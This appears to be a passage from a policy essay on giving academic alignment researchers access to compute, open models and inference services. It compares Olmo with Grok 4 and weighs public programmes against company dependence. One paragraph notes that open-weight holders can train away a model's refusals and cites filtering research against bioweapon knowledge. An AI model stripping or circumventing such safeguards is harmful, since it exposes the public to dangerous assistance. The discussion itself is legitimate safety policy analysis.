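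Resemblance alone doesn't prove that those pairs caused the fault, so the researchers removed the highest-ranked pairs and retrained the model, which reduced the fault by 63%. Swapping the pairs' labels instead, so that the model learned to prefer the rejected answers, reduced it by 78%. An outsider couldn't have run this test on an ordinary open-weight model, because both changes require the original pairs. The same method could identify which pairs teach a model to stop asking clarifying questions, and a university would need only a few chip-hours per retraining run for a model with 7 billion parameters.

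Fully open models have generally been weaker than the best open-weight ones, which limits what such studies can show about frontier systems. However, Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a December 2025 update, achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4 has about 3 trillion parameters, more than 90 times as many as the Olmo model.

How Olmo compares with Grok 4 depends on the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the Allen Institute reports a score of about 83% for Olmo, and xAI reported about 79% for Grok 4, but on a later set of problems. Grok 4 is clearly ahead on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition (about 92% against 78%), and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (about 88% against 57%). Olmo can therefore substitute for a much larger model in research on some programming tasks, but not in research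 on behaviour that depends on broad scientific knowledge. None of these tests covers conversation with users.

### Shared inspection services

Even loading a very large open-weight model can take several linked servers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded service led by Northeastern University, keeps large models loaded for many researchers to use. According to Antypas, it aims to let scientists probe and alter the internals of trillion-parameter models.

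A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read and which to change. The service runs the model once with those changes and returns the requested values. For example, a group could record a layer's activations on vague and clear requests, find the direction in which the two differ, and strengthen it to see whether the model asks more questions. Because many users share one loaded copy of the model, the group uses the chips only for the few seconds its request takes.

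The service suits short experiments on a fixed model better than training a new one. It also depends on developers releasing weights. A company could run a similar service for its closed models and return measurements without releasing the weights, although it would have to limit how much anyone could extract.

### Objections to these remedies

Public programmes spend far less than companies do. The $35 million for NAIRR's new centre is a thousandth of the estimated cost of Colossus 2, and it pays for coordination and support, not for a comparable machine. Expanding Britain's AIRR twentyfold would give it the equivalent of about 110,000 of Isambard-AI's current chips, a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has. If the capacity of the largest single site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than 300-fold in five years, and AIRR would fall further behind despite its expansion.

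That is a strong reason not to expect universities to train frontier models, but it has little bearing on the experiment in the table above, which fits inside one award. The median paper in the study by Hao and colleagues used four GPUs. For groups working at that scale, the conditions of access probably matter more than the size of the largest machine.

Access is uneven too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of NSF's shared systems between 2014 and 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. It also points out that preparing a proposal takes time, and that staff with heavy teaching loads have the least to spare. In the British open-access call, previous use of GPUs also counted in an applicant's favour. Start-up and Gateway awards help because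 a group can use a small one to produce the test results that a larger proposal needs.

Priorities can also move away from alignment. In November 2026 the US Department of Energy opened Lux, a machine with more than 4,000 GPUs. Half its time goes to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, and the rest is for sale, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Reserving a fixed share of computing time for alignment, or creating a separate fund like Britain's, would give researchers more security than listing alignment as a focus area.

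Universities also depend on companies for many of these resources, and the companies can stop providing them. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues reported that the cloud services Nvidia, Amazon and Google had contributed to NAIRR were "on pause". A developer can likewise keep its next model closed. Researchers can keep the copies of earlier models they already have, but these become less informative about current systems over time.

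The form of public support may affect how much researchers depend on companies. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) finds that public funding, and time on public machines in particular, is associated with more use of open-weight models in scientific papers, while credits for commercial services are associated with less. These associations may not be causal, since scientists who already want a closed model have more reason to apply for credits. Still, a programme that mainly hands out credits is unlikely to build much capacity to work without the companies.

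Funding open models directly is a more lasting solution. In August 2025, NSF and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute to build open models for science, and Apertus shows that a small country can train an open model on its own supercomputer. Neither approach is fully independent of companies yet. Nvidia supplies about half of the $152 million, and the Allen Institute trained the reasoning version of its Olmo 3 model on preference data whose preferred answers came from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A researcher who traced Olmo 3's failure to ask a clarifying question back to that data would be studying Qwen's behavior as much as the Allen Institute's choices.

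Open weights carry a risk of misuse, because anyone who has them can train away the model's refusals and the developer can't withdraw them. The danger grows with the model's abilities, so it is a better argument against releasing the strongest models than against releasing the ones most academic alignment work needs. Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that material, and their other abilities didn't suffer. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so filtering reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

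User feedback is the hardest gap to close. One of the sample requests that Michael and Middelkoop praise suggests a partial solution. It is for $16,000 of OpenAI credits to answer visitors' questions for a year on a scientific data portal with about a million visitors a month. The budget covers 75 million output tokens a month, or 150,000 answers if a typical answer has 500 tokens. That is enough to test within days whether a change reduces corrections from 30% to 25% of conversations. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.9% would take at least four months, even if every answer counted as a separate conversation.

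A university that ran such a portal on an open-weight model could retrain the model and compare versions, as Meta does. It would need users' consent, an ethics review and staff to keep the service running after its computing allocation ended. The results would apply mainly to that portal, because people who look up scientific data differ from people who ask a chatbot about their health or marriage. But the portal would give researchers access to real users with their own goals, which a grant of computing time cannot provide.
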